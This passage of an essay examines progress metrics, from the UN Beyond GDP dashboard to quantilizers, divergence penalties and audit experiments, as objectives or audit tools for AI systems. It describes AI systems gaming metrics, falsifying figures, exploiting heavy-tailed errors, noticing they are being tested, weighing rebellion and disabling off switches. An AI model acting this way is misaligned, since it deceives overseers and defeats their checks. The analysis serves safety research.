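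In the forest example, suppose the government acts on what it learns with probability *q*, and otherwise clears the forest for 10 whatever the forest is worth. Waiting is then worth 3 + 20*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 13 + 10*q*, which exceeds the 20 from clearing the forest now only if *q* is above 0.7. A civilization likewise benefits from reflection only if the conclusions affect what powerful people and AI systems do. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in the same series that future people are unlikely to converge on the best outcome by default. If so, keeping options open has little value unless people also improve how they make decisions, which is presumably why viatopia includes careful reflection as well as open futures.

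### When keeping options open is a mistake

An option is worth nothing if nobody ever uses it, but an AI system told to maximize the number of futures open to humanity would treat every firm decision as a loss. It would stop a town from building a bridge, or anything else, on a site because building there would rule out other uses. Quasi-option value avoids this fault because it includes the benefit of choosing well once the information arrives. The OECD accordingly warns against treating it as a separate component of an asset's value and describes it as a reminder to make decisions rationally. But calculating quasi-option value requires figures for how good each outcome would be. Option value can therefore improve how people act on a measure of progress when they lack information, but it can't replace the measure.

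Preserving the present state of the world also preserves what is wrong with it. If the people living in the forest had no clean water until the farms came, so that preserving the forest yielded −1 now instead of 3, waiting would be worth 19 and the government should clear it. Impact penalties are similarly biased toward the status quo. AUP would heavily penalize a robot for curing a common disease, because the cure would change how well the robot could achieve many goals. It would not penalize the robot for letting people die whom it could have saved, because they would have died anyway.

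Defenders of the long reflection can answer that waiting is worthwhile only where people might learn something that would change the decision. No plausible discovery would justify slavery, so delaying its abolition had no option value. People can stop such wrongs at once and still postpone other decisions, such as who owns other star systems. This answer is good in principle, but in practice someone has to judge which questions are still open, and those who profit from a wrong usually argue that it needs more study.

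It is sometimes better to close an option than to keep it open. The formula for the forest implies that an extra option can never hurt, but it assumes a single decision-maker who always picks the best one. If 100 laboratories can each make a lethal virus, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of releasing it, the chance of at least one release within a year is 63 per cent. Governments have argued for decades over whether to destroy the last known stocks of smallpox virus, which two laboratories hold. Destroying them would end some research, but keeping them preserves the option of releasing the virus, which almost nobody wants. Closing one option can also protect many others, as when a constitution stops an elected leader from abolishing elections. A sensible measure would count these protected options too, so an irreversible act would sometimes improve the score.

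All of this requires somebody to decide which options matter. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so it has much the same problem as the axioms that rank menus by counting their options. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights for the states from human feedback, which would bring back the judgements the method was supposed to avoid.

In one gridworld, an agent using attainable utility preservation (AUP) was penalized for changing its ability to achieve other goals, and five random goals were enough to keep it from pushing a crate into a corner. In SafeLife, a single goal greatly reduced side effects in most tasks. Very different goals often depend on the same things, so damage to those things interferes with many goals. Poisoning a river, for example, harms farmers, swimmers, brewers and fish. A rough list of options may therefore be enough to block an AI system's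 most destructive actions until people have examined them. But it would probably miss the death of a language, because hardly any randomly chosen goal requires that language, so its speakers would have to add it to the list.

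## Dashboards, minimum floors and limited optimization

If one metric leaves out too much, people can track several. They can also keep a flawed metric and stop an AI system from optimizing it too hard. Adding metrics is the more popular idea, and governments at the United Nations are now discussing how to do it.

### Thirty-one indicators and no headline number

In May 2026 the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) proposed a dashboard with four components:

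| Component | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Poverty, the share of wealth held by the richest 1 per cent |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, natural assets |

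Nearly half of the 31 indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect them. The dashboard covers goods that the Human Development Index leaves out, such as biodiversity and unpaid care work, but it has gaps. For example, no indicator would directly register the end of free elections, and the nearest ones are satisfaction with public services and confidence in the civil service. The experts accept that they only partly covered peace and human rights. They think no metric can meaningfully capture torture or forced disappearances, and they want institutional safeguards alongside the indicators.

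They could not agree on a headline number. One option they discussed was average household income, adjusted up for countries more equal than a fixed reference level and down for less equal ones. Another would also reduce the figure when health, environmental quality or other goods fell short of a benchmark, such as the median. That option would make a poor objective, because a country whose life expectancy was ten years above the benchmark could lose all ten years without lowering its figure.

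Governments began talks on the proposals in May 2026. The organizers received more than 160 submissions over the summer, and opinions were split over whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single index. According to the United Nations (2026), the talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia. Consultations come first, followed by negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

Bizikova and Adhikari's review of the published reactions found that most writers welcomed the dashboard, but some doubted that governments could work with 31 indicators. GDP might then remain in use simply because it is a single number. A UNU commentary likewise calls headline indices critical because scattered indicators fail to steer decisions. People disagree less about what to include, and the harder problem is combining the elements. A study described in the Green European Journal mapped over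 200 alternatives to GDP and found strong agreement on the basic ones.

### The ranking inside a dashboard

Fleurbaey, who advised the expert group, argues that anyone who makes consistent decisions must combine a dashboard's indicators. Suppose a minister approves a project that raises average income by $500 and shortens healthy life by a month, then rejects one that raises income by $300 for the same loss. The minister is treating a month of healthy life as worth between $300 and $500. Further decisions narrow the range and reveal the other trade-offs, until an observer could write down the formula the minister is in effect using. If the dashboard has no headline number, each decision-maker has to come up with such a formula alone.

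The argument depends on priorities being consistent, but a parliament can value health highly one year and less the next because different parties won, and some people would call that democracy rather than a mistake. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley draws a different lesson from goals that can't be reduced to one another, arguing that a very capable AI system should not have a single utility function.

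But Fleurbaey's point is harder for an AI system to avoid than for a parliament. A system that makes millions of decisions either applies some ranking or contradicts itself on a large scale. If its developers tell it only to improve the dashboard, its training will determine how much health it gives up for income, and they may not learn the ratio until the system has acted on it.

One rule that needs no weights is to act only when no indicator gets worse. This rule would block nearly every policy. If a policy had an independent 10 per cent chance of worsening each of the 31 indicators, it would have only a 4 per cent chance of worsening none. The rule would also block some harmless changes, because the dashboard's inequality indicators get worse when a rich woman's income rises, even if nobody else's falls.

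Fleurbaey therefore wants statisticians to start from a theory of what makes a society good, derive an index from it, and build a dashboard that explains why the index moved. Each of the four main schools of ethics would get its own index and dashboard. For believers in equal opportunity, for instance, statisticians could replace each person's score with the average for people of the same background. If farmers' children averaged 4 and lawyers' children averaged 8, the index would reflect that gap but not the differences within each group.

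### Floors, geometric means and lowest scores

Some ways of combining indicators limit how far an optimizer can sacrifice one for another. Suppose a country has indicators for income, health and schooling, but none for political freedom. All four goods stand at 6. Each point of income or freedom uses one unit of resources, each point of health uses two, and each point of schooling uses three, so the country uses 6 + 12 + 18 + 6 = 42 units. An AI system can move these units freely among the four goods, but no good can fall below zero. The table shows where the country ends up.

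| What the AI system maximizes | Income | Health | Schooling | Political freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (today) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The average of the three indicators | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The average, with a floor of 5 for each indicator | 17 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The geometric mean | 14 | 7 | 4.7 | 0 |
| The lowest of the three scores | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Maximizing the average puts all resources into the indicator that takes the fewest to improve. The result is so extreme because further gains in this example never take more resources than earlier ones, but maximizing the average would still favor that indicator if they did.

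A floor is a minimum level for one indicator that the system may not go below, whatever it gains on the others. Floors prevent the worst results, but they don't stop the system from lowering an indicator to its minimum. With floors of 5, health and schooling fall from 6 to 5. Setting the floors at today's levels would keep both at 6, with the third indicator at 12.

The geometric mean rewards balanced spending, so the system spends 14 units on each indicator. Because schooling takes many units to raise, its score ends up below where it started. Maximizing the lowest score treats the three indicators most equally, but the system would give up any amount of income to raise schooling slightly, as long as schooling had the lowest score.

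These rules belong to one family, given by Fleurbaey's formula for averaging across people, which also works across indicators. Its parameter *ρ* sets the aversion to inequality. The formula gives the plain average when *ρ* is 0 and the geometric mean when *ρ* is 1, and it approaches the lowest score as *ρ* grows. With *ρ* at 2, the country would end up with about 10.1, 7.2 and 5.8. No value of *ρ* would protect political freedom, because spending on it never raises the result. The last row of the table is in a way the most worrying, because anyone reading the dashboard would see every indicator improve.

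Setting a floor for political freedom as well would help, and the measure could be crude, since it only has to detect a severe decline. But somebody has to think of including it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) observes that constraining a system in this way moves the difficulty from writing a good objective to choosing good constraints.

A floor set on a national average can also hide people who fall below it, since an average health score of 5 could mean that half the people score 10 and half score 0. Nor can any policy guarantee that a floor will hold. If a system may accept a 1 per cent chance of breaching a floor each year, the chance of at least one breach in 50 years is 39 per cent, but if it may accept no chance at all, it can't do anything. The UN experts add that figures for several of their indicators currently arrive two to four years late, so a fast optimizer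 could push an indicator far below its floor before anyone knew.

Floors also make fraud more rewarding. In the example, meeting the floors for health and schooling takes 25 of the 42 units. A system that could falsify the health and schooling figures would be free to spend all 25 on income.

### The worst case across rival indices

An AI system could also treat Fleurbaey's indices like the UN dashboard's indicators and maximize whichever is lowest. If one plan scored 9, 8, 7 and 3 on the indices for the four schools of ethics and another scored 5 on all of them, the system would choose the second. That plan scores lower on three of the four indices but does not score very badly on any.

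The rule assumes that a 5 on the libertarian index means as much as a 5 on the utilitarian one. Somebody has to set those scales, and doubling one of them can change which plan the rule selects, so the rule hides trade-offs just as a dashboard does. If a faulty index always read 2, every plan that scored at least 2 on the others would have the same lowest score, and the system would have no reason to prefer any of them.

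Requiring that no index fall below today's level avoids the need for a common scale, because it compares each index only with itself. But it lets every school of thought veto any change that would lower its index, which would have blocked many reforms that people now admire. Like the rules for indicators, it doesn't protect a good that none of the indices measure.

### Picking from the best of ordinary actions

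Limiting how hard an AI system optimizes can also protect goods that nobody listed. The simplest limit is a target that counts as good enough, such as growth of 3 per cent. But the system could meet that target by building a second system that maximizes growth without limit.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, proposed a better limit called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely the person would be to take each one. It ranks these actions by the metric, keeps the top 1 per cent, say, and picks one at random. A system told to reduce cancer could in theory do so by spreading another fatal disease, so that people died of that first. A quantilizer would be unlikely to do this, because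 people almost never try it.

A quantilizer that keeps only the top 1 per cent of actions makes each of them 100 times as likely as before and rules out the rest. Expected harm is the sum of each action's harm multiplied by its probability, so it can be at most 100 times what it would be under the base distribution. If ordinary budget decisions have one chance in a million of ending free elections, the quantilizer's decisions have at most one chance in 10,000, even though its metric ignores elections. The same limit applies to good ideas, so a brilliant reform that officials would think of once in a million tries comes up at most once in 10,000.

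How hard should a quantilizer push? Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as the metric's score plus a hidden part that the metric misses. If the hidden part is never positive, and ordinary behaviour loses at most *k* to it on average, then a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction *q* of actions will on average achieve at least

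(average score of the top fraction) − *k*/*q*.

Suppose ordinary decisions average 1 on the metric, the top tenth average 3 and the top hundredth average 5, and *k* is 0.1. Copying ordinary behaviour guarantees 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Picking from the top tenth guarantees 3 − 0.1/0.1 = 2. Picking from the top hundredth raises the average score further but lowers the guarantee to 5 − 0.1/0.01 = −5.

If the hidden part has an upper limit but could be arbitrarily bad, some quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee of any strategy. This guarantee covers every hidden value consistent with *k*, including ones nobody has imagined. If the hidden part could be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, copying ordinary behaviour is the only strategy with any guarantee.

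Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty metrics. Systems that maximized the metric failed in all three. One, told to make a walking robot lean forward, made it fall over, and another trapped a pinball so that it bounced forever. Quantilizers got better true scores than these systems in every task. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of human players with the walking robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantees applied.

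Quantilization depends on ordinary actions being fairly safe. This is doubtful for governments, whose ordinary actions have included starting wars, and no one knows what ordinary behaviour would be in an economy run by machines. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes each step of a three-step plan separately, choosing from the top 1 per cent of actions each time, a harmful sequence can become a million times (100 × 100 × 100) as likely as under ordinary behaviour.

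A developer can easily get the same bound, at least for single answers. If a language model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, no answer is more than 100 times as likely to be kept as it would be if the model wrote only one, because it has to be among the 100 to be kept. Building the limit into a system that plans for itself is harder, and a researcher at Forethought calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

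The loss from stopping at 100 answers may be small. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a bound for cases where the true quality of answers is normally distributed. Even a perfect judge who picks the best of *N* answers gains at most √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations over an average answer, which is 3.0 for 100 answers and 4.3 for 10,000. The loss is much larger where a few options are enormously better than the rest, as the eradication of smallpox was.

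### Soft maximization

A soft maximizer usually picks high-scoring actions but sometimes picks others. Heitzig and Potham use this for their human power metric, in case it misses some aspect of power. Their scores are always negative, with better actions closer to zero, and the probability of choosing an action with score *Q* is proportional to

(−*Q*)^(−*β*ᵣ).

A higher *β*ᵣ means harder optimization, and they raised it to 5 in their simulation. An action that scores −1 is then 2⁵, or 32, times as likely as one that scores −2. If those were the only two actions, the robot would take the worse one about 3 per cent of the time, which makes it less useful. The loss could be large if the worse action is irreversible.

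The protection is weaker than a quantilizer's because the choice isn't tied to what people ordinarily do. If an exploit scored −0.1, it would be 100,000 times as likely as an honest action that scored −1. Soft maximization therefore relies on harmful actions scoring only slightly better than harmless ones. The result also depends on how the robot's model divides up the options. A million slightly different versions of a mediocre action would together be more likely to be chosen than a single excellent one, and a million versions of a harmful action could make every other choice unlikely.

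Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes another way to make extreme gains less attractive. Developers would train AI systems to value extra resources less the more they already have, so that a system would take $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100. The main purpose is to make a misaligned system prefer a modest payment to a risky rebellion. A system that valued growth in this way would avoid wild gambles, but it would still accept a certain gain in output that took away people's political freedom.

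### Penalties for departing from known behaviour

Developers of chatbots already limit optimization in a related way. They start from a model that behaves acceptably, train it to score well, and subtract a penalty for changes in its behaviour. The usual penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ *π*(*a*) × ln(*π*(*a*)/*π*₀(*a*)),

where *π*₀(*a*) is the probability that the original model takes action *a*, and *π*(*a*) is the probability that the new one does. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero.

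Laidlaw and colleagues explain why this can work. People choose a proxy because it tracks what they want when behaviour is familiar. When people drive normally, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. An AI system that controlled some of the cars might raise the average speed by keeping other cars off the motorway, and higher average speeds would no longer go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that maximizing the proxy minus a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true goal. The weaker the original correlation, the larger the penalty must be.

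They recommend two changes to the usual penalty. One is to compare the situations a system brings about as well as its actions. An AI official who acts normally except for signing one mining concession has hardly changed its actions, but the country may look different for decades. The other is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

Σ (*p* − *q*)²/*q*,

where *q* and *p* are the old and new probabilities of each situation and action. It reacts much more strongly when a system makes a rare event common. If something used to happen once in 10,000 times and now happens once in 100, the KL divergence is only 0.04, but the chi-squared divergence is 0.98. Systems trained to stay close to familiar situations did better by the true goal in all the tests, which included simulated traffic, a pandemic, the control of blood glucose, and a chatbot.

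Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the metric's errors are heavy-tailed. In a set of national accounts, for example, an error of at least a million dollars might occur once in a billion entries, and an error of at least a billion dollars once in about 30 trillion. An AI system could add $100 to the average entry by overstating one entry in 10,000 by a million dollars, at a KL divergence of about 0.001. It could add the same $100 by overstating one entry in ten million by a billion dollars, at a divergence of about a millionth. The penalty keeps shrinking as the overstatements get larger and rarer. The system would behave normally almost all the time, and nobody would be better off.

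Training won't necessarily find such a strategy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence will both grow without limit, in which case true value might still rise. They are more worried about the common practice of fixing the divergence. A system that already cheats occasionally can then raise its score by cheating more severely and letting the quality of its honest work decline. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, gradually relaxing the penalty keeps raising true value. They also point out that capping the metric prevents this kind of failure.

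The chi-squared penalty is more robust. A standard inequality limits the change in any quantity's average to the square root of (chi-squared divergence × the quantity's variance under familiar behaviour). If the harm from ordinary decisions has a standard deviation of $1,000 and the divergence is 0.01, average harm can rise by at most $100. Like the quantilizer's bound, this covers harms that no indicator measures. But the bound requires a finite variance, and the errors in the national accounts example are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite.

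All these penalties depend on familiar behaviour being acceptable. In a country where officials routinely take bribes, an AI system would be penalized for refusing them. The penalties also limit the good a system can do. If true value is normally distributed under familiar behaviour, a KL divergence of 2 allows an average gain of at most two standard deviations, however capable the system is.

### An AI system that is unsure of its objective

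Developers could also build a system that treats its metric as evidence of what people want rather than as the goal itself. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a version of this called inverse reward design. The system assumes that its designers chose a metric that led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, and it infers which goals would have made that metric a sensible choice. In their example, a robot's designers had thought about grass and dirt paths but not lava. The metric is consistent with lava being either harmless or terrible, so a cautious robot goes around it.

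A progress metric chosen today would give a powerful AI very little evidence about what to pursue in an economy without workers. While people need jobs to live, someone who cares only about output and someone who cares only about living standards might both choose GDP. These goals diverge once machines do the work, so a cautious AI would avoid policies that are terrible for either one. But it would also avoid good policies that nobody had anticipated.

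Assistance games go further by letting the system learn from people as it acts. The system's objective is whatever people want, which only they know. Say a policy is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to them. If the system goes ahead, the expected value is 2. If it lets people stop the policy, and they stop it only when it is bad, the expected value is 5. The system therefore has an incentive not to disable its off switch.

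This reason weakens as people become less reliable. If they make the wrong decision with probability *e*, letting them decide is worth 5 − 8*e*, which falls below 2 once *e* is above 0.375. The reason also disappears if the system becomes certain, rightly or wrongly, that the policy is good. Asking also takes time, and a system that makes millions of decisions can ask about only a few.

The method also assumes that the correct objective is among those the system considers. If every candidate objective is some mixture of income, health and schooling, the system will ask people how to weigh the three and may learn the weights very accurately. But it will devote no resources to political freedom, and when people object to no longer having elections, it can only interpret their objections as mistakes.

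## Using progress metrics to audit AI systems

An AI system that interprets people's objections as mistakes won't report that anything is wrong, so somebody else has to check what it has done. Progress metrics work better for these checks than as objectives. GDP is a poor guide to how much of people's leisure an optimizer should trade for output, but if a country's GDP drops by a tenth in the year after an AI system takes over its ports, that is reason to investigate the ports. An audit criterion doesn't need the right trade-offs or a complete list of goods, as long as people investigate before they act on it.

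Unlike an optimizer, an auditor of an AI system needs figures that neither the system nor its developer can influence. Similarly, a baker can plan next week's baking from the bakery's own accounts, but a bank that lends to the bakery wants figures from someone who gains nothing by making the business look good.

The auditor also needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the system. An optimizer choosing between two policies doesn't need one, because subtracting the same baseline from both doesn't change which is better. The auditor also needs up-to-date figures, whereas an optimizer can act on forecasts to pursue a result that nobody will measure for decades. If damage doubles every six months, it will have grown 64-fold since an auditor's three-year-old figures were collected.

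### Auditors whom the factories paid

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit yearly reports by outside auditors since 1996. Many of these factories choose and pay a private firm to do the audit. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but measuring everything properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported.

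*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of an auditing reform on 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and had engineering colleges repeat a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

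Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates in chimney smoke, while independent repeat readings found that 59 per cent did. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the repeat readings. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent across all pollutants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the reformed one, so the reform didn't work merely by attracting more honest auditors. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones improved most.

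Duflo and colleagues tested the reform only as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers if there were no repeat readings, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers without random assignment. Some false reporting remained even under the full package. Auditors placed 39 per cent of their particulate readings just under the limit, but only 14 per cent of the repeat readings fell there.

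More frequent inspections had less effect. The same team's report for a research funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a parallel experiment that raised government inspections from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more factories for violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution didn't clearly fall. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

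An AI company that chooses and pays its own evaluator is in the same position as a factory under Gujarat's old audit system. A regulator could charge every company a fee, assign evaluators at random, and have a different evaluator repeat some of the tests. It could also check for results clustered just inside a pass mark, a pattern that exposed the Gujarat auditors and is suspicious no matter who reports the results.

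### Roads with missing gravel

An audit can be honest and still miss most of the problem. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money. Normally a village had a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. Before building began, Olken told officials in some villages that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

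Olken estimated how much money had gone missing by sending engineers to dig samples out of every finished road, ask suppliers about prices and ask villagers about wages. Test roads had shown how much material is lost during construction without theft. On average, 24 per cent of the reported spending was missing. The certainty of an audit lowered the missing share by about eight percentage points, but nearly 20 per cent was still missing in the audited villages.

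The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which rarely prove theft. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which suggests they replaced one kind of corruption with another. An AI system under audit, or the company that runs it, could similarly shift its misconduct to areas the auditors don't check.

Olken also tried to get villagers to watch the officials. Hundreds of invitations in each village raised attendance at the meetings about spending by about 40 per cent, but had no clear effect on the total amount missing. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the data in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that public participation reduced losses in villages without an audit, but not in audited ones. They argue that people make less effort to monitor a project when they know a credible authority is doing it. If that's right, officially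 certifying an AI system may lead users and journalists to stop looking for problems they would otherwise have noticed.

### Air monitors and the officials they judged

Automatic measurement removes some opportunities to cheat. Until 2012 or later, environmental bureaus in Chinese cities collected air-pollution readings and passed them to the central government, which judged city leaders partly on the results. The government then connected the stations to a network that sends every reading to the capital in real time. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities.

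Reported levels of PM10, particles less than a hundredth of a millimetre across, rose by 35 per cent. The instruments that measured PM10 had not changed. Satellite measurements of haze, which can be used to check reported pollution as night lights are used to check reported GDP, showed no increase. The air was as dirty as before, so cities must have been under-reporting. Greenstone and colleagues could make separate estimates for 74 cities, and in 33 of them the increase was too large to be chance. Poorer and more polluted cities had hidden more.

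The false readings probably did harm while they lasted. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the study's results and found that they held up under other methods. They estimated that online searches for face masks rose by 200 per cent after the switch. The government was also publicizing pollution more at the time, so the corrected figures may not explain the whole increase.

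City leaders then had to find other ways to improve the figures. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton into the samplers, and elsewhere they sprayed water near the sensors. Many cities legally cleaned the air around the monitors. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* finds that pollution close to automated monitors fell by 3.2 per cent compared with places further away. HKUST's *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025) reports that 72 cities had ordered measures such as limits on traffic or coal near the monitors, in 121 documents, and that satellites were 10.1 per cent less likely to detect industrial activity within three kilometres of a monitor. People who lived near the monitors breathed cleaner air, but their readings now overstated how much the air had improved in the rest of the city.

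In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private companies to run them. It paid the companies itself and spread each one's stations over several provinces, so that none would grow too close to a local government. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that cities responded by giving these companies other work. The chance that a city had awarded a contract to the company running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

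After such a contract, pollution readings at the city's stations fell, but satellite measurements showed no change. The city also took action against fewer polluters near the stations. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that the contracts undid between 65 and 130 per cent of what the reform had achieved in these cities.

An auditor can lose its independence within a few years, even if everyone follows the rules meant to protect it. An evaluator of AI systems, for example, might hope to sell the developer other services or rely on it for free computing power. Satellite measurements of pollution remained useful because nobody's career depended on them, although they are much less precise near the ground than measurements from a station. It is therefore worth keeping a crude measure that nobody has a reason to corrupt, even after a more precise one becomes available.

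### What would have happened anyway

The experiments in Gujarat and Indonesia could show what caused the changes because the reforms were assigned at random. An auditor can do the same with an AI system if a government introduces it in some places before others. Suppose an AI system takes over the job centres in 20 of a country's 40 districts, picked at random. After a year, average life satisfaction has risen from 7.0 to 7.2 in those districts and from 7.0 to 7.3 in the other 20, so the system seems to have left life satisfaction 0.1 points lower than it would otherwise have been. An auditor who looked only at the districts with the system would see a rise and could mistake the system for a success.

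Even that result could be luck. If yearly changes typically vary by 0.3 points from one district to another, random variation alone will shift the comparison by about 0.1 points. The auditor would need about 140 districts in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect this small. Few countries have that many available, so progress metrics are much better at detecting large harms than small ones.

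The comparison also fails if the system affects the districts that don't have it. Olken worried that officials would behave better just because auditors were visiting the next village, so he assigned audits at random to whole subdistricts instead of single villages. An AI system's effects could spread much further. If it persuades employers to move 1,000 jobs from the comparison districts to the districts that have it, the gap between the two groups grows by 2,000 jobs, although the country has gained none. Once such a system runs the whole economy, there is nowhere left to compare it with, so the best time to make the comparison is while many people still live without it.

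Ruan and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots. Most trials compare one way of using AI with another, such as talking versus typing, so they can't show whether people would be better off not using it. The researchers call for trials in which some participants don't use AI at all.

They also want faster figures than surveys provide, drawn from sources such as health records and workplace data. These would help because official statistics can be years late, but quick figures are easy to misread. Ruan and colleagues warn that a rise in the use of support services might mean that more people are in distress or that help is easier to get. Watching many quick figures also produces false alarms. If an auditor follows 20 of them and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in any month, there will be at least one false alarm in about 64 per cent of months. Quick figures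 are therefore better for deciding what to investigate than for shutting a system down automatically, unless the possible harm far outweighs the disruption of a pause.

### Retraining until one passes

A developer can ruin a good audit criterion without altering the data. If a system fails the audit, the developer can retrain or replace it until one passes. No system is rewarded for its score, but the developer is still selecting systems by score, so the criterion has become a target.

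Suppose an audit catches 90 per cent of harmful systems, and a developer knows how to build only harmful ones. Each new system has a one in ten chance of passing. After 22 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is about 90 per cent, and its certificate looks the same as one that a safe system earned on its first try. Auditors should therefore ask how many systems failed before this one. Retraining a failed system is usually worse than building a new one, because it can push the system towards the faults that the audit doesn't detect. A failed audit should prompt a search for the cause, and the auditor should then check the repaired system with a test the developer hasn't seen.

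Keeping the test hidden helps less if developers use earlier scores to adjust their systems. Without such adjustments, a hidden test is very reliable. If a developer fixed a million systems in advance and tested each on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the chance that any of them would score more than ten percentage points away from its true level would be below 1 per cent.

Now suppose that the developer does use the scores. The systems know nothing and guess every answer, so each is right about half the time. The developer tests a batch of them, reverses all the answers of any system that scored below half, and combines the batch into one system that answers by majority vote. The combined system knows nothing either, but on average it does very well on the hidden test:

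| Systems tested first | Score on the hidden test | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 50% |

The developer never saw a correct answer. The scores alone revealed enough about the 1,000 questions to ruin the test.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, used ideas from privacy research to keep hidden data useful for longer. Their method compares each result on data the developer can see with the corresponding result on the hidden data. If the two nearly agree, the developer learns only that. If they don't, the developer gets the hidden result with random noise added. Either way, the developer learns very little about the hidden data.

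According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions one can answer with a hidden sample of *n* items grows exponentially with *n* if nobody chooses a question based on earlier answers. With ordinary reuse, where each question can depend on earlier answers, the number is only proportional to *n*. The reusable holdout makes it proportional to *n*². For a test with 1,000 items, ordinary reuse allows roughly a thousand questions and the reusable holdout roughly a million, ignoring constant factors. Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman had already shown that it is hard to do much better than *n*².

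An automated training process could reach a thousand uses in an afternoon. The limit is much lower for national statistics because there are only about 200 countries. Anyone who repeatedly tunes an AI system's policies against country-level data will soon be fitting them to chance features of those countries.

Statisticians who run a survey can avoid this problem by drawing a new sample of people each time. But neither a new sample nor the reusable holdout corrects a fault in the criterion itself. If developers keep discarding systems until one raises life satisfaction, they may end up with a system that lowers people's expectations, and it will score just as high in any sample of the people it has influenced.

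Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in one alignment test. Similarly, the Gujarat factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. Progress metrics are less vulnerable to this problem than pre-release tests because they record what happens in ordinary use, all year round. A system that behaved well whenever its results might be measured would have to behave well nearly all the time, at least in the areas the metrics cover.

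### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and colleagues have worked out in some detail how a company or government might use progress metrics to decide whether to keep an AI system. Their Flourishing Metrics cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and combine surveys with records such as sickness absence and air quality. A society's total flourishing is

*F* = Σ *ω*ᵢ*F*ᵢ,

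where *F*ᵢ is how well person *i* is doing and *ω*ᵢ is that person's weight, which can favour the worse off. Return on Flourishing is the change in this total divided by the resources that produced it:

RoF = Δ*F* / *C*.

In Ruan and colleagues' main example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs, starting with some units and using the others for comparison. Output rises by 15 per cent, errors fall by 12 per cent and the company makes money. But the workers have less autonomy, feel less secure and find less meaning in what they do. Ruan and colleagues would have the company redesign the jobs, for instance by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains, even though the results would count as a success in an ordinary business case.

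A positive return is not enough for approval. Ruan and colleagues would ordinarily approve or expand a system only if it also meets four other conditions:

- No important dimension of flourishing falls below a threshold agreed beforehand.
- No group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures, time periods and assumptions about causes.
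- The system does at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

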